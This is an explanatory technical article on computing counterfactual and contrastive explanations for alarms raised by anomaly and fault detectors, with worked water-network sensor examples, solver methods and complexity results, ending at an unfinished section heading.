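# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations for anomaly and event detectors in monitoring systems

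## What is a counterfactual explanation of an alarm?

A monitoring system watches a stream of data, such as the pressures in a water network or the logs of a computer system, and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Its detector is a function that takes this data and returns alarm or no alarm. A counterfactual explanation of an alarm describes how the data would have had to differ for the detector to return no alarm. For example, "If pressure sensor A had read 48 m instead of 44 m, there would have been no alarm." The best-known counterfactual explanations concern decisions about people, especially loan applications, and researchers have since applied the idea to detectors of leaks, faults and other events.

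The person who wants the explanation usually has a decision to make. An operator at a water utility who sees an alarm at night can send a crew to dig for a leak, send a technician to look at a sensor, or wait. The raw readings often don't show which to choose. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small leak can be indistinguishable from noise, that a leak may be far from any sensor, and that a faulty sensor can distort the picture of the whole network. Automatic detectors catch more leaks than people do by eye, but they still make mistakes. Artelt and colleagues also argue that operators who can't see why a detector made its decision will tend to think it misses more than it does. They base this on the general psychology of loss aversion and did not test it on operators.

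### How a detector reaches an alarm

Most detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how abnormal the input is, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, groups them by whether they compute the score from predictions, distances or densities.

A prediction-based detector predicts each reading and scores the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and observed readings. The prediction can come from a forecasting model, which predicts the next value from earlier ones, or from a virtual sensor, which predicts one sensor's reading from the readings of the others. Artelt and colleagues build a virtual sensor for every pressure sensor in their network. Each is a linear regression on the recent average of the other sensors' readings, with a weight of zero on the sensor's own reading.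 They fit the weights on a period known to be free of faults. The detector raises an alarm if any residual exceeds a threshold, which they suggest setting a little above the largest residual from that period.

Other prediction-based detectors take in a whole window of readings, try to reproduce it, and use the reconstruction error as the score. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) explains that the model learns to reproduce normal data well because they are abundant, but reproduces anomalies poorly. Reconstruction is the most common approach among deep-learning detectors, according to *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026). Forecasting may still do better on readings that are odd only in their context, for instance in a series that changes quickly.

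Distance-based detectors measure how far a stretch of data lies from its nearest neighbours or from the nearest cluster of normal data, and density-based detectors measure how sparse the data around it are. Neither kind makes a prediction. According to *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), a paper on monitoring electricity production, these methods often lack the context that staff without a background in time series need. This criticism seems fair, because a residual at least belongs to a particular sensor, whereas a large distance from every normal day on record doesn't identify anything an operator can inspect.

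Finally, where records of past events exist, engineers can train a classifier on readings labelled "leak", "sensor fault" or "normal". The classifier returns a probability, which triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Artelt and colleagues get their labels by simulating leaks and sensor faults on a digital model of the network. They use the classifier after the alarm, to tell a leak from a sensor fault.

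Engineers choose the alarm threshold in different ways. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data, so about one training window in twenty would have set off the alarm. One of the rules in *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) flags about one training observation in a hundred. Other engineers test many thresholds and keep the one that best balances missed events against false alarms, which requires labelled events. The choice depends on how many false alarms are tolerable, and it also affects the explanation, because with a higher threshold a smaller change in the readings would have kept the alarm silent.

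### An example with three sensors

Three pressure sensors, A, B and C, normally read 50 m each (engineers give water pressure as the height of the column of water it could hold up). For each sensor, the detector has a virtual sensor that predicts its reading as the mean of the other two. The detector raises an alarm when any residual exceeds 2 m. Suppose sensor A fails and reads 44 m.

| Sensor | Reading | Prediction (mean of the other two) | Residual |
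|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 m | 50 m | 6 m |
| B | 50 m | 47 m | 3 m |
| C | 50 m | 47 m | 3 m |

All three residuals exceed the threshold, although nothing is wrong at B or C. The predictions for B and C are wrong because they use A's bad reading. An operator who saw only the residuals might well conclude that something had happened at all three places.

If A had read 48 m, the residuals would have been 2, 1 and 1 m. None exceeds 2 m, so the detector would not have raised an alarm. The altered readings (48, 50, 50) are a counterfactual, meaning a changed input, similar to the real one, on which the detector decides differently.

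### Why explain by contrast?

The case for this form of explanation comes from philosophy and psychology. It starts from the observation that "why?" is usually short for "why this outcome and not that one?" An answer to the longer question is a contrastive explanation, and the alternative outcome is the foil. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to build up reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries. Both caused the famine, but which one explains it depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind.

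*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. One of its main findings is that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and that the foil, the alternative they compare it with, is what they had expected. This makes the question easier to answer, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases and can leave out, or not even know, the other causes. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) illustrates this with a program that labels a picture as a crow. If someone simply asks why, a good answer lists the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If someone asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie, most of that list is useless because magpies have beaks and feathers too, and the main difference is the magpie's white colouring.

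An operator normally expects a quiet shift, so the foil is "no alarm", but other foils are possible. Miller adopts a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts within one object, between objects, and over time. In a water network, an operator could ask why there is an alarm rather than none, why there is an alarm in this district but not in the next, or why there is an alarm now when there was none yesterday. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has an implied foil. In their view, people also ask non-contrastive questions out of curiosity, and those call for the full causal explanation. An operator who has to decide what to do that night is probably not asking that kind of question, though an engineer writing the incident report the following week might be.

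The foil and the counterfactual are easy to confuse. The foil is an outcome ("no alarm"), and the counterfactual is an input that would have led to it (48, 50, 50). *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, but also says that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible decisions. The distinction is clearer with a classifier that can output "leak", "sensor fault" or "normal", because "why a leak rather than a sensor fault?" and "why a leak rather than normal?" need different answers.

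The argument from contrast fits alarms less neatly than it fits crows and magpies. "No alarm" is the negation of "alarm", and Miller reports Lipton's view that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. The foil alone therefore doesn't narrow the answer, so the method relies on the further requirement that the counterfactual be similar to the real input. The philosophical argument supports the method, but the case for it also depends on how one measures similarity, which is an engineering matter. In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by a psychologist of reasoning, Byrne (2019) cautions that some counterfactuals help people understand and others do not, and that what psychologists know about the counterfactuals people imagine themselves should guide the choice.

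An operator can also ask why there was no alarm when a reading looked so low. A useful answer may be a semi-factual, which is an altered input that leaves the detector's decision unchanged.

### The smallest change as a formula

Most computational work goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their standard example is an applicant who did not get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The general pattern is that a system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and everything else unchanged, it would have returned a different score. The best counterfactual is the one that alters the values as little as possible. To find it, they solve

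$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the real input, x′ is the counterfactual, f is the model being explained, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes outputs that differ from y′. The second, d, is the distance between x and x′. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice, one solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′.

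The three-sensor example shows the effect of λ when f is the largest residual, the target is 2 m, distance is measured in metres, and only A's reading can vary. With λ = 1, the minimum is at 47.5 m, where A's residual is 2.5 m and the alarm still sounds, because the last half metre would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. With λ = 10, the minimum is at 47.95 m. As λ grows, the minimum approaches 48 m but never reaches it, so when applying the formula to a detector, it helps to set the target slightly below the threshold.

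For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation measures how much an input ordinarily varies. A one-metre change therefore counts as small for a pressure that swings by several metres every day, but large for one that hardly moves. Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most inputs exactly as they were, whereas minimising the sum of squares tends to spread small changes across all of them.

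### What it adds to a feature attribution

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the decision. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a current version for sensor data. The method replaces a sensor's values with values from similar windows of data, records how far the detector's output falls, and averages over several windows. If the output in the three-sensor example is the largest residual and the replacement value is 50 m, replacing A's value lowers the output from 6 to 0. Replacing B's or C's value changes nothing, so A gets an attribution of 6 and the others get 0.

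That is correct and tells the operator where to look, but it leaves out the pressure at which the alarm would not have sounded. Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022) make a stronger criticism in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*. They argue that an attribution on a time series often does little more than highlight the anomalous stretch, which the user could already see. A counterfactual shows, alongside that stretch, the nearest alternative that the detector would have accepted as normal. For a patient's blood glucose, this would be a curve that stays within the non-critical range.

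The closest counterfactual puts A at 48 m, the limit of what the detector accepts as normal, whereas A usually reads 50 m. An operator who took 48 m for the healthy pressure would be wrong by 2 m. How much the counterfactual adds depends on the detector. Virtual sensors already provide a predicted value, but a density-based detector or a large neural network may not show an expected value, and then the counterfactual is the only source of one.

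### Valid, close, sparse and plausible

An alarm usually has more than one counterfactual. In the example, if B and C had both read 46 m and A had stayed at 44 m, the residuals would have been 2, 1 and 1, and again there would have been no alarm. Researchers judge the candidates by four criteria. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the detector's decision, close if it differs little from the real input, sparse if it changes few inputs, and plausible if the monitored system could have produced it. Sulem and colleagues set out much the same list for anomaly detectors in 2022, adding reasonable computing time. *ConceptCF* (2026), a method for time series, still reports validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

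| Readings of A, B, C | Valid | Total change | Sensors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 50, 50 | no | 3 m | 1 |
| 48, 50, 50 | yes | 4 m | 1 |
| 50, 50, 50 | yes | 6 m | 1 |
| 44, 46, 46 | yes | 8 m | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 144 m | 3 |

The last row is a warning that valid counterfactuals can be absurd when the detector is poor. This detector only checks whether the sensors agree, so it raises no alarm when the network has no pressure anywhere. That makes the counterfactual valid, because validity depends only on the detector's response.

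Plausibility is the hardest of the four to specify, since it takes knowledge that the detector may not contain. In an early test on students' grades, a search by Wachter and colleagues with an unscaled distance returned a student with a grade-point average of −1.6. Artelt and colleagues warn that an unrestricted search can produce negative pressures. In time series, the shape of the curve is often what makes a counterfactual implausible. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) describes a heart trace with an abrupt peak, produced because the method altered single values and ignored how each one affects the next. Favoring closeness can make this worse, because the search for a counterfactual is essentially the same as the search for an adversarial example, a tiny alteration that makes a classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Sulem and colleagues note that keeping a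 change small often conflicts with keeping it plausible, for instance when the anomaly is a spike. The smallest change is to trim the spike just enough to stop the alarm, but the result may still be a curve that no healthy system would produce.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of validity. A counterfactual is weakly valid if its new values change the decision when the other inputs stay the same, and strongly valid if they change it whatever the other inputs are. "A at 48 m" is only weakly valid, because the alarm would still have sounded if B had dropped to 40 m. Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for classifiers whose inputs take finitely many values, no method can always return an explanation, build it entirely from new values, and make it strongly valid. An operator should therefore read a counterfactual as a statement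 about a single alarm, with the other sensors as they were, and not as a rule that A is fine above 48 m.

A sensor may also have influenced an alarm even if it does not appear in the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues make this point about decisions on people, where a counterfactual that does not change race is no evidence that race played no part. The counterfactual "if A had read 48 m" does not mention B and C, but the alarm depended on them too, because without their 50 m readings there would have been nothing to compare A's reading with.

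### Three things an operator may mean by "why"

"Why is there an alarm?" can be a question about the detector, the plant, or the next step. A counterfactual answers the question about the detector. Wachter and colleagues write that such statements describe a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person is honest.

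In the example, sensor A was broken. Suppose instead that A works and a leak beside it has lowered the pressure there to 44 m, with B and C still at 50 m. The readings are the same, so the detector computes the same residuals, and the closest counterfactual is again A at 48 m. The same explanation therefore fits two different events, and refining the search cannot distinguish them because the data are identical in both cases.

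Some papers do not clearly separate changing a detector's input from changing the system it monitors. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) describes the method as revealing the factors responsible for an anomaly by altering the series slightly until it no longer counts as anomalous. Sulem and colleagues write that users want to know what to change in the input data to keep the anomaly from recurring. This wording does little harm for loan decisions, because an applicant who earns more changes both their actual income and the model's input. A sensor's reading, however, can change while the monitored system stays the same. A technician could add 4 m to A's reading in the software, which would stop the alarm but not the leak. Tests with known faults can measure how often the sensor in the counterfactual is also where the fault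 occurred.

The right response depends on the event in the plant and on facts outside the data, such as the cost of a night call-out or whether a hospital lies downstream. The counterfactual can still help the operator decide what to check first. Here it would be sensible to check the pipe next to A with a portable gauge before anyone starts digging. If the gauge shows 50 m, the sensor is wrong, and if it shows 44 m, the crew should go.

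## How is the smallest change that would silence an alarm computed?

For a detector with anomaly score s and threshold τ, finding the closest counterfactual means solving

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x')\le\tau$$

As before, d is the distance between the real input x and the altered input x′. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, use this constrained form as their basic definition. The formula of Wachter and colleagues is the weighted form, which replaces the condition with a penalty. Recent papers usually put the weight on the distance instead:

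$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\bigl(s(x'),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\, d(x,x')$$

The loss ℓ measures how far the score is from the target y′. Because λ multiplies the distance term, the solution approaches that of the constrained form as λ shrinks. According to *Counterfactual Training* (2026), most methods solve a variation of this problem, often with extra penalties that encourage properties other than closeness.

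If no permitted change silences the alarm, the constrained form has no solution, and a good solver will report that. The weighted form always returns an input, but the alarm may still sound on it, so one has to run the detector on that input before showing it to anyone.

Even a valid result may not be the smallest change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls a counterfactual strong if every smaller change would have left the decision the same. Most algorithms in practice produce weak counterfactuals, which are simply inputs that get a different decision.

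### How the distance measure picks the answer

Take the three sensors again, with A at 44 m and B and C at 50 m, and consider only A's detector. It raises an alarm when A's reading differs by more than 2 m from the mean of B and C. Suppose B and C may change but A's reading may not. The mean of B and C would have to fall from 50 m to 46 m, so B and C would have to drop by 8 m in total. They can share the drop in many ways:

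| Readings of A, B, C | Sensors changed | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 42, 50 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 44, 44, 48 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 44, 46, 46 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

The first row changes the fewest sensors, as does its mirror image, with C at 42 m. The last row has the smallest sum of squared changes, because squaring makes one large change add more to the sum than two moderate ones. The sum of absolute changes is the same in every row, but only because B and C have equal weight in the prediction.

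Minimising the number of changed readings gives the shortest explanations, but it ignores how far each reading moves and can require trying one combination of sensors after another. A network with 29 sensors has more than 500 million combinations. The usual alternative is to minimise the sum of absolute changes, which is much easier and also tends to leave most readings unchanged.

A linear virtual sensor shows why. Suppose it multiplies the reading of each other sensor k by a weight w_k and adds up the results, and suppose the prediction has to move by r metres. Moving sensor k alone takes |r|/|w_k| metres, so the cheapest option is to move only the sensor with the largest weight. No mixture costs less. Minimising the squared changes gives a different answer:

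$$\delta_k=\frac{r\,w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Every sensor with a non-zero weight now changes by an amount δ_k proportional to its weight. For A's detector, both weights are ½ and r is −4 m, so B and C each drop by 4 m, as in the last row of the table.

Neither answer depends on which sensor is faulty. When changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, the smallest change for a linear detector whose own reading can't change will involve the same sensor at every alarm, until that sensor reaches a limit such as zero pressure. Dividing each change by the sensor's ordinary variation may select a different sensor, but it will still select the same one every time.

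### What may change decides what can be blamed

In the table above, the broken sensor, A, stays at 44 m while the healthy ones drop. An operator who read "there would have been no alarm if B and C had read 46 m" would inspect two working sensors. The solver worked correctly, but A's reading is not an input to A's virtual sensor, so a search over those inputs cannot identify A as the faulty sensor.

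B's detector compares B's 50 m with the mean of A and C, which is 47 m. If B's reading stays fixed, that mean has to reach 48 m to silence the alarm, so A and C have to rise by 2 m in total. Raising A to 46 m or C to 52 m would be enough. The broken sensor can now appear in the explanation, but the calculation gives no reason to choose it over the healthy one. C's detector gives the same result with B in place of C.

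The picture changes if a detector's own observation may vary too:

| Detector | Readings that may change | Smallest total change that silences it |
|---|---|---|
| A's | B and C | lower B and C by 8 m in total |
| A's | A, B and C | raise A by 4 m |
| B's | A and C | raise A and C by 2 m in total |
| B's | A, B and C | lower B by 1 m |

Raising A by 4 m silences A's detector with half the previous total change, because each metre added to A closes the gap by a metre, while each metre taken off B or C closes it by only half a metre. An operator would want this answer, but it depends on the distance measure. Minimising squared changes would instead raise A by about 2.7 m and lower B and C by about 1.3 m each.

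However, letting the observation change does not solve the problem in every case. The smallest change that silences B's detector is now to lower B by 1 m, even though B is healthy. An engineer therefore has to decide which readings may change before running any solver, and that decision determines which sensors the explanation can identify as the cause.

The problem also appears at a realistic scale. In *One Explanation to Rule them All*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022) simulated 434 scenarios, each with one faulty pressure sensor, in part of a water network with 29 pressure sensors and two flow sensors. They computed a separate counterfactual for each virtual sensor, noted which sensor it changed most, and took the most common choice as the suspect. This scored 0.00 at finding the faulty sensor. The counterfactuals were very sparse, but almost all of them changed the same wrong sensor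 most, which Artelt and colleagues attributed to properties of the individual models. The largest-weight argument above is one possible explanation. A single explanation that had to silence all the detectors together did far better.

### Linear, differentiable and tree-based detectors

The right solver depends on the shape of the detector. Linear virtual sensors are the easy case. A residual stays within the threshold when

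$$-\tau\ \le\ \sum_k w_k x'_k+b-x'_i\ \le\ \tau$$

where x′_i is the sensor's own reading and b is a constant. These are two linear inequalities, so with the sum of absolute changes the whole task is a linear program, and with squared changes it is a quadratic program. Both belong to convex programming, in which an answer that no small step can improve is also the best answer overall. The solver therefore returns a strong counterfactual. An engineer can add further linear conditions, for example that no pressure may be negative or that a trusted flow meter keeps its reading, and the problem stays convex.

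Forecasting and reconstruction networks are usually nonlinear, but they are differentiable, so one can calculate how the score responds to a slight change in each input. Gradient descent on the weighted form starts from the real readings and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, until the objective stops improving. In a reconstruction model, changing a reading also changes its reconstruction, so there is no simple formula like the one for linear sensors.

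Gradient descent is weak when the objective has several local minima, because the search ends in whichever one it reaches first. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) argue that such methods depend on where the search starts and can give unstable results even for the same person. In a control room, two runs on the same alarm could therefore point to different sensors.

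Gradients don't help with tree ensembles. A tree applies a series of tests such as "is A below 46.3 m?", and its output stays the same until a reading crosses one of these split points. Isolation forests, a common type of anomaly detector, are tree ensembles that split the data at random and treat a reading as abnormal if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

Parmentier and Vidal solve the problem exactly for tree ensembles using mixed-integer programming, which combines yes/no choices with continuous quantities. Their program records whether the altered input goes left or right at each level of each tree. Constraints ensure that one set of readings fits all these choices, so that A cannot be above 47 m in one tree and below 46 m in another. The solver then searches the combinations, discarding whole groups that cannot improve on the best answer so far.

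They also express an isolation forest in the same program by requiring the altered input to have a large enough average depth across the trees. They and *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) use this condition to keep counterfactuals for another model plausible. When the isolation forest is itself the detector, an altered input that meets the condition raises no alarm.

On eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees, the exact method took between half a second and three seconds per explanation on average. An older heuristic called feature tweaking found changes 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as necessary on six of the datasets, and no valid change on the other two. With 500 trees, the exact method finished the hardest case within two minutes. Two earlier exact methods had not finished that case after five hours. The datasets covered loans, bail, spam and similar subjects, so the times could differ for data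 from a plant.

The smallest change can be computed with constraint programming, which narrows the range of values each input may take, or with MaxSAT, which translates the problem into logical clauses. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna and Emine, 2026) compares both with mixed-integer programming on ten datasets, including how good an answer each method has found if it is stopped early, which matters to an operator who is waiting. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) rates constraint programming the most versatile, and MaxSAT the best when each tree casts a single whole vote.

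Sometimes an engineer can only feed inputs to a detector and observe the result, for instance because a vendor runs it. Evolutionary methods then keep a pool of altered inputs, vary them at random, and retain those that silence the alarm with little change. This can take many trials. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) reduces the number by estimating the boundary between alarm and no alarm and testing the inputs that reveal most about it.

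### Detectors based on density

The local outlier factor (LOF) is one of the most widely used density-based scores, and it defeats most of these solvers. It compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its k nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(x)}\frac{\rho(q)}{\rho(x)}$$

N(x) is the set of x's k nearest neighbours. The density ρ of a point is one divided by its average "reachability distance" to its own neighbours. The reachability distance from p to q is the larger of the ordinary distance between them and the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 is normal, and a common threshold is 1.5.

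The calculation is difficult because the score jumps. If the normal readings of a single sensor are 49, 50, 51 and 52 m and k is 2, a new reading of 44 m has a LOF of 3.67. As the new reading rises towards 47 m, its score falls smoothly to 1.67. Just above 47 m, it replaces 51 m as one of the two nearest neighbours of 49 m, and its score drops to 1.46. The alarm therefore stops at a jump, which a gradient calculated on either side does not reveal.

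Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, get around this by dividing the space of possible inputs into regions within which no list of neighbours changes. Inside a region, the score is smooth almost everywhere. Their method, short for "density-based counterfactuals for outliers", works as follows:

1. List the nearest neighbours of the flagged point, and the nearest neighbours of each of those neighbours. Together these lists identify the region.
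2. Freeze the lists and use a gradient-based solver to find the closest point whose score, calculated with the frozen lists, is within the threshold.
3. Draw up the lists again at that point. If they are the same, the point is a valid counterfactual and the search ends.
4. If they differ, start again from the new point with the new lists. If the search has already started from that region, take the next point from a queue of places that the solver visited outside its region.
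5. Give up if the queue is empty.

In the example, the solver uses the lists drawn up at 44 m and arrives at 47.5 m. The lists are different there, so the search has to start again from that point. The method examines only the regions it passes through, because mapping all of them would be far too slow. It accepts the first valid answer, so it may miss a closer one in a region it never entered.

On 50 public datasets, the method found a valid counterfactual for every outlier. BayCon, a general-purpose method, found one for 84% of outliers on average, and EACE, a genetic algorithm, for 38%. When Amico and colleagues ran their own solver without the regions, it succeeded for at most half the outliers on any dataset and for none on many. The average time per explanation was about three seconds or less on most datasets and 20 seconds on the slowest.

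An obvious shortcut is to move the outlier onto the nearest normal point, which worked 88% of the time when tested. It can fail because adding a point there changes the densities. In one example, the normal point scored below the threshold of 1.5, but after the outlier was moved onto it, both scored 1.56.

The user can forbid changes to certain inputs. When up to half of the inputs were fixed at random, the share of outliers with a valid counterfactual fell from 100% to 87%, so an engineer who fixes too many inputs may get no explanation. The user can also require a score of at most 1.25 instead of 1.5, which moves the counterfactual away from the detector's threshold and into a denser, more plausible region.

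### How hard can the search get?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-hard problems nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Artelt, Olsen and Tierney collected the known results for finding the closest counterfactual:

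| Polynomial time | NP-hard |
|---|---|
| a single linear classifier (perceptron) | a combination of several perceptrons |
| a single decision tree | an ensemble of trees |
| monotonic classifiers | neural networks with ReLU units |
| k nearest neighbours, continuous inputs and Euclidean distance | k nearest neighbours, yes/no inputs |

In a monotonic classifier, raising an input can only push the decision in one direction. A gas alarm is monotonic, for example, if more gas never silences it. For classifiers written as logical formulas, Amgoud and Cooper conclude that finding most of the kinds of explanation they study is NP-hard.

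The smallest change is hard to compute for a combination of linear models in general, but not for the three virtual sensors. Their alarm stops only if every residual is within the threshold, which just adds more linear inequalities to the program. Extra requirements can also make an easy problem hard. If a neural network has to approve each counterfactual as plausible, the problem for a single perceptron becomes hard and moves to the right-hand column. Setting a minimum for each pressure keeps it easy.

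Artelt, Olsen and Tierney prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly optimal answer for the weighted form with yes/no inputs. The result covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models. It holds even if "nearly optimal" allows an objective 2^(p(n)) times the optimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial.

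The proof converts 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, into a search for a counterfactual. 3-SAT asks whether some setting of yes/no variables makes a given formula true. From the formula, the proof constructs a small network that takes the variables as inputs and outputs 0 if they make the formula true, or at least some enormous number M if they do not. The counterfactual must have output 0. M is so large that any answer with the wrong output misses the optimum by more than the permitted factor. A fast method guaranteed to stay within that factor would therefore find a setting that makes the formula true whenever one exists, and so would solve 3-SAT quickly.

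The enormous factor comes from the penalty for a wrong output, not from the distance. The proof rules out a fast method that always finds a valid counterfactual, near or far. This matters less for a monitoring system, because it normally has records of quiet periods when its detector raised no alarm. Any of those readings is a valid counterfactual unless it breaks a restriction on what may change. Finding a close one remains difficult. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, for a ReLU network with n neurons, a fast method can return a counterfactual roughly ln n times as far away as the closest one. For a thousand neurons, that is a factor of about seven.

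The new theorems cover discrete inputs, such as valve positions or the presence of an event in a log. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney state that they do not apply to continuous inputs, which include pressures and temperatures. The theorems also describe the worst case, and the table lists tree ensembles as hard even though Parmentier and Vidal found optimal counterfactuals for theirs in seconds.

Parmentier and Vidal want optimal counterfactuals to become a requirement for trustworthy systems, while Artelt, Olsen and Tierney think it may be reasonable to accept one that is good enough to be useful. There is a strong case for the stricter view in loan decisions, because applicants have to earn any extra income that a poor search adds to their target. Nobody has to carry out the change in an alarm explanation, so a somewhat larger change than necessary does little harm in itself. A poor search does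 more harm when it changes the readings of sensors that could have stayed as they were, because a crew then goes to inspect those sensors.

If an explanation has to appear within seconds, there is still time to compute the smallest change exactly for a linear detector. For a tree ensemble, it makes sense to run an exact solver with a time limit and keep the best valid answer found by then. For a neural network, one more run of the detector confirms that the proposed change would have silenced the alarm, but there is usually no time to prove that no smaller change would have worked. The message to the operator should then be "there would have been no alarm at 48 m", without claiming that this was the smallest change that would have worked.

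## Can the explanation be built from recorded normal data?

A search for the smallest change can return readings that no real machine could produce. Engineers can easily rule out negative pressures in a water network, because there are only a few dozen sensors and they know the limits of each. Monitoring software on a supercomputer, however, records hundreds of metrics from every node (one of the computers that make up the machine). Many are counters whose highest value and rate of change depend on the hardware. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* that even counters with the same name can mean different things on different processors. One of their data sets has 839 metrics, and nobody is likely to write limits for all of them by hand. Without limits, a method that varies summary statistics at random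 can give the classifier a run in which a metric's 75th percentile is lower than its median.

The altered readings in a counterfactual explanation can be taken from recorded normal data. A trace recorded on the same system stays within that system's limits, even if nobody knows what they are.

### How CoMTE swaps metrics

The method, known as CoMTE, explains a classifier that takes a time window of metrics and returns a probability for each class, such as "healthy" or "memory leak". To explain an alarm, it looks for a change that would make the classifier return "healthy":

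1. Among the healthy runs in the training data that the classifier labels correctly, find the few nearest to the alarmed run by Euclidean distance.
2. Take one of these runs, called the distractor, and copy the whole trace of one or more metrics from it into the alarmed run.
3. Run the classifier on the mixture, and search for a small set of swaps that brings the probability of "healthy" to 0.95.
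4. Repeat with the other distractors and keep the best result.

If S is the set of swapped metrics and x′ is the mixture, the search minimises

$$L=\Bigl[\bigl(\tau-f_c(x')\bigr)^+\Bigr]^2+\lambda\,\bigl(|S|-\delta\bigr)^+$$

Here f_c is the probability of the wanted class, τ is 0.95, |S| is the number of swapped metrics and δ is 3. The plus sign turns negative values into zero, so the loss doesn't penalize a probability above 0.95 or an explanation of up to three metrics. Ates and colleagues took the number three from Miller's survey. Unlike the distances in the previous section, this loss does not depend on how far each reading moves.

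All the swapped traces come from a single distractor, a run that the classifier already labels healthy. Swapping every metric must therefore produce a healthy label, so a solution always exists. An administrator can also look up that run's logs.

Suppose the classifier raises an alarm for a memory leak, which is a program that keeps claiming memory without giving it back. The probabilities below are invented:

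| Metrics copied from the healthy run | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| page allocations | 0.70 |
| huge-page allocations | 0.40 |
| free memory | 0.30 |
| network packets | 0.10 |
| page allocations and free memory | 0.90 |
| page allocations and huge-page allocations | 0.96 |

A page is a small block of memory, usually 4 KB. A greedy search tries each metric alone and keeps page allocations, which raise the probability most, to 0.70. The target is 0.95, so the loss is (0.95 − 0.70)², or 0.0625. The search then tries adding each remaining metric. Huge-page allocations bring the probability to 0.96, so the search stops with a loss of zero. The administrator sees both metrics plotted for the run being explained and for the healthy run.

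Ates and colleagues got the same two metrics when they explained a real test run with a deliberate memory leak. Page allocations make sense, because the leaking program kept requesting memory in regular bursts. Huge-page allocations are more surprising, because a leak doesn't have to cause them. Ates and colleagues suspect that their training data were biased, because their short test programs left memory less fragmented than usual. The explanation was therefore useful for finding a quirk of the classifier, but an administrator who took huge-page allocations as a symptom of leaks would have been misled.

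### Why the search takes shortcuts

With 839 metrics there are about 98 million sets of three or fewer, and each would need a run of the classifier. Greedy search needs only about 2,500 runs to pick three metrics from one distractor. Random-restart hill climbing is faster still. It starts from a random set of swaps, tries small random changes to the set, and keeps any that don't raise the loss. After too many failures it restarts from another random set. CoMTE then removes swaps that make no difference to the probability. If no swaps remain, it uses greedy search instead.

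Finding the fewest swaps is NP-hard. The proof uses the hitting set problem, a known NP-hard problem that asks for the smallest collection of items that includes at least one from each of several groups. Each item becomes a metric with a single reading, and each group becomes a decision tree that votes "healthy" if any metric in the group reads 1. Every metric reads 0 in the alarmed run and 1 in the distractor, so finding the fewest swaps that make every tree vote "healthy" solves the hitting set problem.

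### The tests of 2020

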